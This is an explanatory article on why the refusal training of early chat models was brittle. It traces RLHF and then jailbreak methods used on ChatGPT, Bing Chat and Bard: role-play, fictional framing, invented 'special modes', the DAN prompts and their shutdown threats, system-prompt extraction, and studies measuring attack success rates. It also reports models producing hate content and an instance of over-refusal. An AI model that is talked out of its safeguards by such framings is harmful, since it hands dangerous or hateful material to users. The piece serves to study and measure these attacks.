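# Brittle refusals: how simple rewording got past the safety training of early chat models

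## How early chat models were taught to refuse

A chat model is a program that writes replies to whatever a user types. The companies that released such models from late 2022 onwards trained them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a changed version of such a request that gets the answer anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a day users had jailbroken it, mostly by asking for the same thing in other words, inside a story, or in an odd format. They needed very little skill and no access to the program's internal workings.

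The model behind ChatGPT learned to refuse requests through the same training that taught it to write poems and fix code. It had no list of forbidden topics to check before answering.

### From predicting text to following instructions

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model processes a huge amount of internet text and learns to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "instead of turning left, she turned". By learning to complete billions of sentences like this, the model picks up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. It presumably also picks up roughly how people hotwire cars from car forums and crime novels.

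Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to talk to because it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog. It produced three more story assignments.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" introduced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Its training began with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the replies that a good assistant would give to some 13,000 prompts (the text that users submit), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies.

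Next comes a reward model, a separate network whose only job is to predict which replies people prefer. For this the researchers used 33,000 prompts, and had contractors rank between four and nine replies to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the reward model learned to give the winner the higher score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the model's estimate that people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ is

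$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The contractors themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the target was a bit blurry to begin with.

The last step gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The fine-tuned model writes replies to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximised is this:

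$$\text{objective}(\phi)=E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\rm RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\rm RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\rm SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\rm pretrain}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{\rm RL}(x)\right]$$

Here $E$ means an average, $\pi_\phi^{\rm RL}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\rm SFT}$ is the corresponding probability for the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

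- **The reward**, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score for the reply.
- **The drift penalty** is the part with $\beta$. If the new model and the earlier one find a reply equally likely, the logarithm is zero and nothing happens. If the new model makes the reply ten times likelier, the reply loses about 2.3 times $\beta$ from its score. Without some such leash, the model would drift towards replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes.
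- **The pretraining term** is the part with $\gamma$. It pays the model for still predicting ordinary internet text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension.

This formula has no term for harm. A refusal can score well only if the human rankers preferred refusals to answers, and only on prompts that the reward model treats as similar to the ones they ranked. The drift penalty preserves what the model learned from the demonstrations, including any refusals. The pretraining term pushes the model towards internet text, where a question about hotwiring may well get an answer.

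OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and left teaching refusal to later work. They reasoned that whether a text does harm depends on its use, since someone building a filter for toxic language may need toxic examples. In their own tests, however, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did when the prompt asked for it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, acknowledged that models trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse and called reliable refusal "an important open research problem".

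### Teaching a model to decline

In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with the same method as InstructGPT, using slightly different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3.

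The post contains almost nothing about how the trainers handled harmful requests. OpenAI released some of this information the following February, when it published part of its guidelines for the reviewers who rate replies. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and updated in December, after the launch. The model was supposed to respond to inappropriate content with “I can’t answer that.” OpenAI conceded in its accompanying explanation that nobody could write instructions for every possible input, so reviewers worked from a few categories and a range of example inputs, and the model had to generalize from their ratings to everything else.

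Refusal training relied heavily on generalization. If reviewers reward refusals to a few hundred blunt questions about stealing cars, the training favours refusing blunt questions about stealing cars. No one specifies which pattern the network should learn from these examples, so the training may or may not also favour refusing the same question in a poem or in Portuguese.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives a fuller account of refusal training for GPT-4, which the company announced in March 2023. OpenAI told contractors to reward refusals for certain classes of prompt, and added demonstrations written in the refusal style it wanted. It also used GPT-4 as a grader, with a written rubric. One grade was for a bare refusal, meaning an apology starting with "I" followed by a statement of inability, with no reasons and no use of "we". Part of the training signal therefore depended on how a refusal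 was worded.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, a problem called over-refusal. For example, a model trained not to explain hotwiring might also refuse to explain how an immobiliser stops car thieves. An early version of GPT-4 had this problem. To counter it, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into near-identical harmless ones, and trained GPT-4 not to refuse those.

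The rules have since become more public and more flexible. In May 2024 OpenAI released the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), which was meant partly to guide the people who label training data and was based in part on the company's older RLHF documents. By October 2025 the corresponding passage in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) used the phrase "refusal or safe completion", so outright refusal was no longer the only option for a harmful request.

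### A refusal is generated text

A chat model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. It writes refusals the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes ChatGPT's reply to an early user who asked how to start a car without the key. The reply began with "I'm sorry" and went on, "I am not programmed to provide instructions on how to commit a crime."

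That sentence is not literally true, because no programmer had written a rule about car theft into the model. Training had made the model very likely to begin its reply to that sort of question with an apology, and the most likely text after an apology is the rest of a refusal. Four days after the launch, Willison (2022) wrote in *A new AI game* that developers can't teach such a model never to provide a list of crimes, because it works by predicting the next word.

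The model still has the information about hotwiring that it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning used far less computation than pretraining did. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second). For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and RLHF took 60. OpenAI said this kind of fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and has limited room to teach new ones, because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. This small amount of training still changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but none of the steps aimed to delete what it had learned about cars. They changed which reply the model was likely to give, and a different prompt can change that again.

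### Three layers between a user and an answer

The trained model was only one part of ChatGPT, and people who got round "the filter" in 2022 were often unclear about which part they had got round.

The *trained model* produced the replies, including refusals. The operator could put a *system prompt* before the user's message, a text that the user does not see and that the model processes along with everything else. In ChatGPT's first week, users got it to print what appears to have been its system prompt. This short text identified OpenAI as the maker and included the date, the cutoff of the training data and a note that web browsing was off. It did not list any forbidden topics. A few months later, the system prompt that OpenAI suggested to developers for GPT-4 was a single sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant.

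The *moderation filter* was a separate classifier, a model that labels a text instead of replying to it. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) introduced OpenAI's version, which checked whether a text was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm. ChatGPT used it to warn users or block some content.

A question about hotwiring a car fits none of those categories, and the system prompt did not mention crime. So when ChatGPT declined to answer it, the refusal almost certainly came from the trained model alone, and a rewording only had to get past that model's training to get the answer. The model and the filter are still separate in 2026. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, a separate model produces the moderation scores while the main model "still generates normally", and developers are responsible for acting on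 the scores.

### Counting jailbreaks

Researchers needed a stricter definition than "it told me how to steal a car". Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, supplied one that works well. Let P be a prompt asking for something the model has learned to refuse, such as the plain hotwiring question. A jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ and tries to get an on-topic response to P. The attacker has only the chat window, and can't see the model's internals or edit the system prompt. (The paper also proposes two reasons why such attacks work: goals that conflict inside the training, and kinds of input that refusal training never covered.)

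A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the attack succeeded. Wei and colleagues label each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic response to P, or unclear, for instance because the reply was about another subject. They do not score accuracy, so a confident but useless set of hotwiring instructions counts as a success for the attacker. This is reasonable for testing whether the refusal held, but less so for testing whether the instructions would help someone steal a car.

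The attack success rate is the share of cases that the judge counts as answered, so it depends heavily on whether a case is one attempt or a series of attempts. Suppose a model answers a reworded question one time in ten, and each try is independent. The success rate per attempt is 10%, but a user who tries ten times has a chance of $1-0.9^{10}$, about 65%, of getting at least one answer.

### What OpenAI admitted at launch

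In its launch post, OpenAI warned that rewording a prompt slightly, or just entering it again, could change ChatGPT's answer. It acknowledged that the training to refuse was incomplete and that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions". It also expected its moderation filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some that was fine. VentureBeat (2022) quoted the warning about harmful instructions in its report on launch day.

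However, OpenAI did not warn in the post that a slight rephrase might also turn a refusal into an answer. Its example of sensitivity to phrasing was a question to which the model first responds that it doesn't know the answer, then answers correctly after a slight rephrase. Harmful instructions appear three items later in the list, as a separate problem. A careful reader could have connected the two, and how far OpenAI had done so itself is disputed. OpenAI did ask users to report harmful outputs, especially ones that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", and offered API credits worth up to $500 in a feedback contest.

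## What users found in ChatGPT's first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on a Wednesday, and users who wanted to get past its refusals had managed it by the end of that day. By Sunday night, ChatGPT had more than a million users, according to a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*.

### Release day

Vincent described this pattern in one of the first press reports on ChatGPT, *OpenAI’s new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, in The Verge. ChatGPT refused plain questions about planning a murder or making napalm, but it answered when users asked it to play a character in a film or write a script about how AI models shouldn't respond to such questions.

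Users posted successful jailbreaks on Twitter, mostly as screenshots. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that nobody seemed to have collected them, so he did in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. The subjects included drugs, murder and hotwiring a car. The screenshots are good evidence that the jailbreaks worked at least once, but poor evidence of how reliable they were, because they don't show how many attempts failed first.

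None of these methods changes the information requested. If the jailbreak works, a user who wants to know how to hotwire a car still gets the steps.

Fiction and acting prompts change who supposedly gives the answer. The user asks for a scene in which one character explains the job to another, or tells ChatGPT that it is an actor playing somebody who would explain it. A reader can follow instructions written as dialogue about as easily as a list.

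Other users asked for the reply in a different form, such as a poem or "UwU" speak, a kind of online baby talk. Verse presumably loses some detail, so a poem may be a worse answer than a willing model would have given to the plain question.

A third group made up a story about the situation. One user invented a "Filter Improvement Mode", supposedly for improving ChatGPT's safety filter, in which the model was to answer forbidden questions directly. Another claimed to be testing how language models handle controversial topics. ChatGPT had only the text of the conversation, so it could not check whether any such test was taking place.

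Some users changed the stated purpose of a request by asking for a bad example. They asked for a sample of what a badly behaved AI would write, so that developers could train models not to write it. The excuse had some basis, since OpenAI's own researchers had used similar reasoning about InstructGPT. One user went further and asked ChatGPT to help make language models safer by inventing jailbreaks.

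Finally, some users politely kept asking, with little or no rewording. OpenAI had warned on launch day that repeating a prompt could change the answer, and this apparently applied to refusals too.

Some attempts failed. Mowshowitz included one in which the user wanted the information to make sure a novel was accurate, and ChatGPT still refused. Willison found a few days later that asking for help with a novel could work, so that one refusal doesn't establish that users had to ask ChatGPT to write the fiction itself rather than give a novel as their reason for asking.

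Willison turned jailbreaking into a game in which the player's first message had to be a plain request for ideas for crimes. ChatGPT refused, and the refusal stayed in the conversation, so the model processed it along with everything the player wrote next. According to Willison, this made ChatGPT significantly harder to trick. Players could still succeed by asking it to brainstorm what evil characters in a novel might do, or what a truly good person would do in a world of opposites. Once ChatGPT had started to play along, the earlier messages made it easier to trick, and a request for more and worse ideas eventually produced a suggestion of cannibalism.

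Mowshowitz concluded from the first day that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and that no amount of tuning its output will remove the capability. One day of screenshots from one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but a weaker form of the prediction has held up. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested single persuasive rewordings on three recent Claude models from Anthropic. The rewordings succeeded in 3.1% of cases on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on its successor, Fable 5.1, counting only prompts that each model answered.

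### One request, many methods

On 4 and 5 December a blogger who writes as aizi checked which of the methods still worked and posted the results on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk. Nearly all the tests used the same request, how to hotwire a car, which made the methods easier to compare than in screenshots about different crimes. When asked directly on 5 December, ChatGPT began its reply by calling hotwiring illegal and possibly dangerous, and the blogger treated that as the safe response to get around.

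| Method | What the user added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Special mode, short version | An order to switch to an unsafe mode | Worked on 4 December, then stopped working |
| Special mode, long version | The "Filter Improvement Mode" story | Worked |
| Odd formats | A rap, poem, hints, code, dialogue or baby talk | Worked, but inconsistently |
| Reminders | After a refusal, a reminder of what the conversation was supposedly about | Worked |
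| Ignoring the filter | An order to ignore the content filter | Did not work without reminders |
| Deliberate mistakes | A false statement for ChatGPT to correct | Made no clear difference |

The first two rows show that when the short version stopped working, ChatGPT replied that it could not enter any mode other than its default one. It still entered another mode when given the longer story. The blogger guessed that OpenAI had patched the short version and that length helped, but tested neither idea. A patch that covered one wording and missed a longer version of the same trick would fit training on particular examples. The difference could also be due to chance, since ChatGPT's replies varied from one try to the next.

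The last two rows are the most careful part of the post, because in both the blogger asked whether the advertised trick caused the result. The blogger told ChatGPT to ignore its content filter and got hotwiring instructions, but only after three prompts, and credited the prompt that reminded it not to give warnings.

The idea of making deliberate mistakes to prompt a correction came from the old joke that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. One user had reported that this worked in a conversation about enriching uranium. The blogger could not reproduce the effect with hotwiring and then tried three versions of the uranium conversation: a plain question, a question that named a method, and a wrong statement with a follow-up. The wrong statement brought up a technical term that the reply to the plain question lacked. But someone who already knew the term could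 ask about it directly, and that seemed to get a more detailed answer.

In the post, the blogger gives a count of attempts for only one trick, prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the instructions a model has been given. The blogger used it to make ChatGPT print its system prompt, not to ask about hotwiring, and it worked in five of six tries. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 36% to over 99%, so an outsider could learn little from a handful of attempts.

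### Do Anything Now

People who jailbroke early chat models knew that their prompts might not last. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees' job titles ranged from distinguished engineer to "inventory at a weed farm". Most did it out of curiosity or for fun, and those who didn't do it professionally mostly spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. The paper calls the prompts "fragile" because companies kept updating the models, so a prompt that worked one day could fail the next. The researchers looked for people who shared their methods openly, so the interviews provide little evidence about those who jailbroke models quietly for worse reasons.

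The most famous of these fragile prompts was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that a 22-year-old college student posted the first version on Reddit in December 2022. He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that it took him about an hour and a half of testing. The prompt told ChatGPT to play another AI that was free of its usual rules, and the user could then ask questions in plain words. Users had to build a poem or film scene around a particular request, but one DAN prompt covered a whole conversation, which made it easy to share.

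Slashdot reprinted an early exchange in which the user asked for the date and time. In its usual voice, ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the date; as DAN, it gave 14 December 2022, 12:32 pm. Slashdot thought the date was invented, but ChatGPT's system prompt contained the current date, so the model had probably copied it. The time was presumably made up. If so, the role got ChatGPT to use information it had denied having, but gave it no new ability.

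DAN also produced things OpenAI plainly did not want, including equivocal remarks about Hitler. Within days, some users found that DAN had stopped working on certain questions, such as those about Covid-19, and that reminders to stay in character no longer helped. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. The student told The Washington Post that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" had at some point stopped being enough.

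DAN 5.0, which appeared on 4 February 2023, added a threat. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, DAN started with 35 tokens (here just points in a game), lost four for every refusal, and would cease to exist when they ran out. Users had no power to carry out the threat, but the prompt worked anyway. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that this was due to next-word prediction. When a character in a text is threatened with death, a plausible continuation is that the character gets scared and obeys.

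DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM, for "Simple DAN", followed on 7 February. By then OpenAI seemed to have added more safeguards. Vice could still get ChatGPT to take on the role, but "even as DAN" it refused to say the worst word DAN knew or reveal a government secret. The second refusal proves little, since ChatGPT had no access to government secrets.

OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either outlet. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. In March, Willison (2023) quoted a report on adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and OpenAI adds the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. So users were probably right that OpenAI was working against their prompts, even if they could not tell a fix aimed at DAN from an ordinary update. The press reports show that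 successive versions of DAN worked for at least one user, but researchers only later measured how often such shared prompts worked.

People wrote these prompts for different reasons. DAN's inventor thought ChatGPT's restrictions were also blocking content that should have been allowed. DAN 6.0's creator objected to what he saw as political bias. DAN 5.0's creator told Getahun it was "just a fun task", and partly a way to see how popular the post would get compared with other people's DANs.

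### Requests that were harder to get through

ChatGPT was harder to jailbreak on some subjects than on others. In early December, Benjamin Wittes of Lawfare, a website on law and national security, asked it for antisemitic poems, and it repeatedly replied that antisemitism was bad. The closest he got was a poem that described a banker with a big nose but drew no conclusions from the character's job or appearance.

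Eve Gaumond, who had worked on language models, then took over. *It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023) describes how she asked for a song with a sexist title and received feminist anthems. She kept asking for things to go worse for the heroine, and on the seventh prompt ChatGPT wrote that the woman was less smart than the men. The next morning the approach no longer worked. Every version ended on an encouraging note, even when she repeatedly asked for a sad ending, and Gaumond suspected that OpenAI had tightened something overnight.

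She also found what looks like a problem related to over-refusal. In a story about a German train driver in 1942, ChatGPT's list of what the train might be carrying included troops, supplies and civilians, but not Jews being taken to the camps. It left them out even after she added a crying woman saying the name Moshe. Gaumond and Wittes blamed the rules against offensive content, which is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the model to check.

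About a month later, Wittes interviewed ChatGPT for a podcast. Its replies contained assurances that it would not write the sexist song again, write a speech about Jews in the voice of the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, or trivialise the Holocaust. The assurances were generated text, like its refusals, and Gaumond soon had counterexamples to all of them.

Getting the song took two attempts. Asked for a haiku with the same title, ChatGPT wrote a statement about equality, but it then wrote a rap that was arguably more sexist than the December versions. A direct request involving Himmler still failed, so Gaumond asked biographical questions until ChatGPT identified him, moved on to a notorious speech by Himmler, and had ChatGPT turn the material into a screenplay. The text then turned orange and a warning appeared below it, probably because the moderation filter had flagged what the model's training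 failed to stop.

For the Holocaust, she began with ordinary historical questions and then moved in small steps, asking for the same events in one style after another. This led to a children's story so offensive that Gaumond and Wittes chose not to print it in full. ChatGPT added a note after the story calling this treatment of the subject inappropriate. It refused the next request, to add another antisemitic stereotype, and then refused to rewrite the story it had just produced. Willison had seen the same thing in his game, where a refusal early in a conversation made further refusals more likely.

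The train story had also changed, and now mentioned that Jewish passengers might have been on their way to concentration camps. Gaumond and Wittes rightly present this as an improvement, but a model that would discuss the Holocaust also gave Gaumond more material to work with.

Wittes's early failure and Gaumond's later success don't contradict each other. ChatGPT refused blunt requests for hate speech in both months. Getting around its refusals on Himmler and the Holocaust took a whole conversation led by someone who knew roughly how such models work, whereas a single message had sometimes been enough to get hotwiring instructions.

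### Bing Chat and Bard

Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used OpenAI's technology, had its best-known failure in February 2023, when the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose asked about its "shadow self", a term for the hidden side of a personality. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that it replied with a monologue about the destructive things this self would do. They included hacking websites and spreading false content (Fortune, 2023).

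Roose then asked for something more extreme, specifying that the scenario was completely hypothetical and broke no rules. According to the transcript that Pollack (2023) quotes, Bing Chat wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before a safety override deleted the answer. The hypothetical frame resembles the ones people used on ChatGPT. But this is a weaker example of a jailbreak than the hotwiring cases, because Bing Chat described fantasies without giving instructions, and nobody had established that it would refuse a plainer version of the question.

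The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Google's Bard more systematically after it began rolling out on 21 March 2023. For *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat* (2023), its researchers drew up 100 false or hateful narratives and spent up to 15 minutes on each. Bard produced text promoting 96 of them, in 78 cases without any disclaimer. It usually refused or disagreed when researchers asked simple questions, but they often got past this by giving it a character to play or by replacing letters in "Covid" with digits.

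A score of 78 out of 100 does not show how well rewording worked, because researchers could try several prompts in 15 minutes and the total does not separate plain requests from reworded ones. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested Bard with 100 simply worded requests for content about false narratives. Bard wrote misleading essays for about 76 of them, according to the Bloomberg report in BusinessLive (2023).

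## Shared jailbreak prompts in 2023 and the attempts to block them

DAN was one of many jailbreak prompts that people passed around in 2023. The website Jailbreak Chat collected them and let visitors vote on how well each one worked. A user could copy a popular prompt, add a forbidden question and send it to ChatGPT. Researchers could also run the same prompt hundreds of times and count how often it worked, whereas a screenshot showed only one attempt.

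### Seventy-eight prompts from one website

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests of jailbreak prompts in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They took 78 prompts that Jailbreak Chat had collected by 27 April 2023 and wrote 40 questions on eight subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They put every question into every prompt and sent each combination five times each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost about $400, and the researchers assessed the replies by hand.

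Liu and colleagues sorted 78 jailbreak prompts into three types. Pretending prompts put the question in an invented setting, for example by giving ChatGPT a character to play. Attention-shifting prompts disguise the question as another task, such as translating a text or working out what a program would print. Privilege-escalation prompts tell the model to enter a special mode that supposedly has no restrictions. Pretending appeared in 76 of the prompts, and most of those used nothing else. Liu and colleagues think this is because anyone can make up a setting, which is easier than writing a translation prompt that requires two languages.

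The researchers also divided the types into ten narrower patterns and ranked them. Prompts that simulated a jailbreak succeeded most often, averaging 93.5%, and prompts built around a program succeeded least often, averaging 69.0%. The ranking is not very reliable because, judging by the number of attempts, each of those figures comes from only two prompts.

Across all eight subjects, the jailbreak prompts succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives 87.2% for GPT-4, but its tables show that the figure belongs to GPT-3.5.) Both rates are inflated because both models answered every question on two of the subjects, political campaigning and government decisions, and GPT-4 did so even without a jailbreak. Excluding those two subjects, GPT-4 answered 5% of the plain questions and 66% of the jailbroken ones, while GPT-3.5 answered 83% of the jailbroken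 ones. GPT-4 refused jailbroken questions more often than GPT-3.5, most clearly on hateful and violent content.

Liu and colleagues also compared several versions of DAN. DAN 5.0, which threatened ChatGPT with ceasing to exist, succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while DAN 7.0 succeeded in 196 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. Since 50 of each prompt's attempts were on the two unrestricted subjects, DAN 5.0 succeeded in about 43 of 150 attempts on the restricted ones. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI having started to block the older versions, which is plausible, but the later versions may also have been better prompts from the start.

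### Who wrote and shared them

Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, but people kept sharing prompts elsewhere. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, Discord (a chat platform with many invitation-only groups), prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, mostly identified by the tags users had given them.

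Most of the people sharing jailbreak prompts were amateurs. The researchers counted 803 accounts that had posted them, and 632 of those had done so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each. The most active account shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Bard as those came out.

Until August 2023, most of the prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three quarters appeared on websites, especially FlowGPT, where users could publish prompts for others to run. Prompts typically reached the websites about three weeks after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. Some users tried to slow this spread. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found posts asking people not to share the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

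The researchers grouped the prompts with similar wording into 131 families. Most had fewer than nine members and disappeared within weeks. Only 11 were larger. The earliest of these, made up of DAN and its close variants, stopped spreading after October 2023.

### Three success rates

Shen and colleagues then measured how well the prompts worked. They took 13 "forbidden scenarios" from OpenAI's usage policy, such as fraud, hate speech and financial advice, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They picked five prompts from each of the 11 large families and asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 queries per model. They instructed another language model, ChatGLM, to classify whether each reply answered the question. Its labels matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400 replies.

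For each model, they reported three attack success rates as fractions: the rate for the question without a jailbreak, the average over all 55 prompts, and the rate for the most effective prompt.

| Model | All scenarios: plain | Average prompt | Best prompt | Illegal activity: plain | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.053 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
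| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 | 0.013 | 0.544 | 1.000 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 | 0.127 | 0.493 | 0.853 |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 | 0.113 | 0.468 | 0.967 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 | 0.067 | 0.526 | 0.900 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.893 |

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the test questions when asked directly (the 0.410 figure), and the average jailbreak added fairly little to this, but the questions were based on OpenAI's policy, which covered much more than harmful requests. One of the questions was how to arrange a will so as to pay less inheritance tax. Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying, 80% of those about financial advice and 78% of those about legal opinions. OpenAI had presumably done little to train the model to refuse these, so jailbreaks had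 few refusals to overcome.

The average jailbreak prompt made GPT-3.5 slightly less likely to help with lobbying. When the researchers put a request for campaign emails into one role-play prompt, the model declined in character, on the grounds that its character existed only to satisfy men's desires.

GPT-3.5 refused most plain questions in six scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. In those six, the average rate at which it answered rose from 0.09 for plain questions to 0.60 with a jailbreak prompt. In the other seven scenarios, the rate rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The overall increase was therefore small, even though the increase was large in the scenarios where refusal training had worked.

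Illegal activity is the clearest case, and would include the hotwiring question from ChatGPT's first week. GPT-3.5 answered about one in twenty of these questions when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt. With a popular jailbreak prompt picked at random, it answered about half the time, and with the best prompt it answered all 30 questions on all five tries. The best prompt is what matters for a determined user, who can try a few and keep the one that works.

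Most of these prompts were written for ChatGPT, but they also worked on models from other companies. Dolly is a different case because its developers had not used RLHF and it answered most things even without a jailbreak prompt. In this study, GPT-4 resisted the prompts no better than GPT-3.5 on average, although Liu and colleagues had found it noticeably more resistant. The two teams used different prompts, questions and judges, so neither result refutes the other.

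Less popular prompts were nearly as effective. Shen and colleagues sampled 129 from the small families and found an average success rate of 0.644 on GPT-3.5, with 16 prompts above 0.95. Five of the popular prompts scored above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Any attempt OpenAI made to block shared prompts in the first half of 2023 therefore missed some very public ones.

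### What changed in November 2023

OpenAI let developers choose between dated versions of GPT-3.5, so Shen and colleagues could run the same prompts on three of them.

| GPT-3.5 version | Plain question | Average popular prompt | Best popular prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

Success rates barely changed between March and June. In November the popular prompts mostly stopped working, and 39 of the 55 had success rates below 0.1. That drop is too large to be explained by the judge's errors, which affect a tenth of replies. The success rate for prompts from the small families also fell, from 0.614 to 0.162, although three of those prompts still scored above 0.8.

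GPT-3.5 answered plain questions on forbidden subjects at least as often as before. If OpenAI had made it more careful about these subjects in general, it should have refused more of the plain questions too. Using a jailbreak prompt had become less likely to get an answer than just asking.

Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. GPT-3.5 refused to answer those too, so the surrounding text must have triggered the refusals. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts.

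They could not tell what kind of safeguard it was. A separate filter in front of the model would explain the results, but so would more refusal training. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse well-known jailbreak prompts, the model might refuse anything that came with one, including arithmetic. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard set of jailbreak tests, offers some support for the training explanation. Its researchers saw the same drop through OpenAI's developer interface, which they believed applied no filter to these models.

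They used prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection but their own requests and their own judge. The success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 24.5% for the June version to 2.8% for the November one, while the rate for plain requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. The June figure is far below the 0.671 that Shen and colleagues found, and on these requests the old prompts had barely beaten asking directly even before the block. The two studies disagree on how well the prompts used to work, but agree that they stopped working in November without the model becoming stricter about plain requests. (Anthropic's first Claude model answered only 2.4% of requests in the same prompts, though its interface did include a filter.)

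The most popular prompt on Jailbreak Chat asked the model to play an amoral AI adviser. In mid-2023, Wei and colleagues found that it succeeded on 97% of a small set of harmful requests to GPT-3.5. *JailbreakBench* (2024), another standard test, reports a 0% success rate for it on the November version of GPT-3.5 and on a GPT-4 version from January 2024. The JailbreakBench researchers thought OpenAI had probably patched the prompt because it was so popular. It still worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, whose developers had apparently not blocked it.

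However, the November version of GPT-3.5 was still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. In the same tests, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it succeeded 71% of the time. OpenAI seems to have blocked the prompts it knew about, but these rewritten requests were new.

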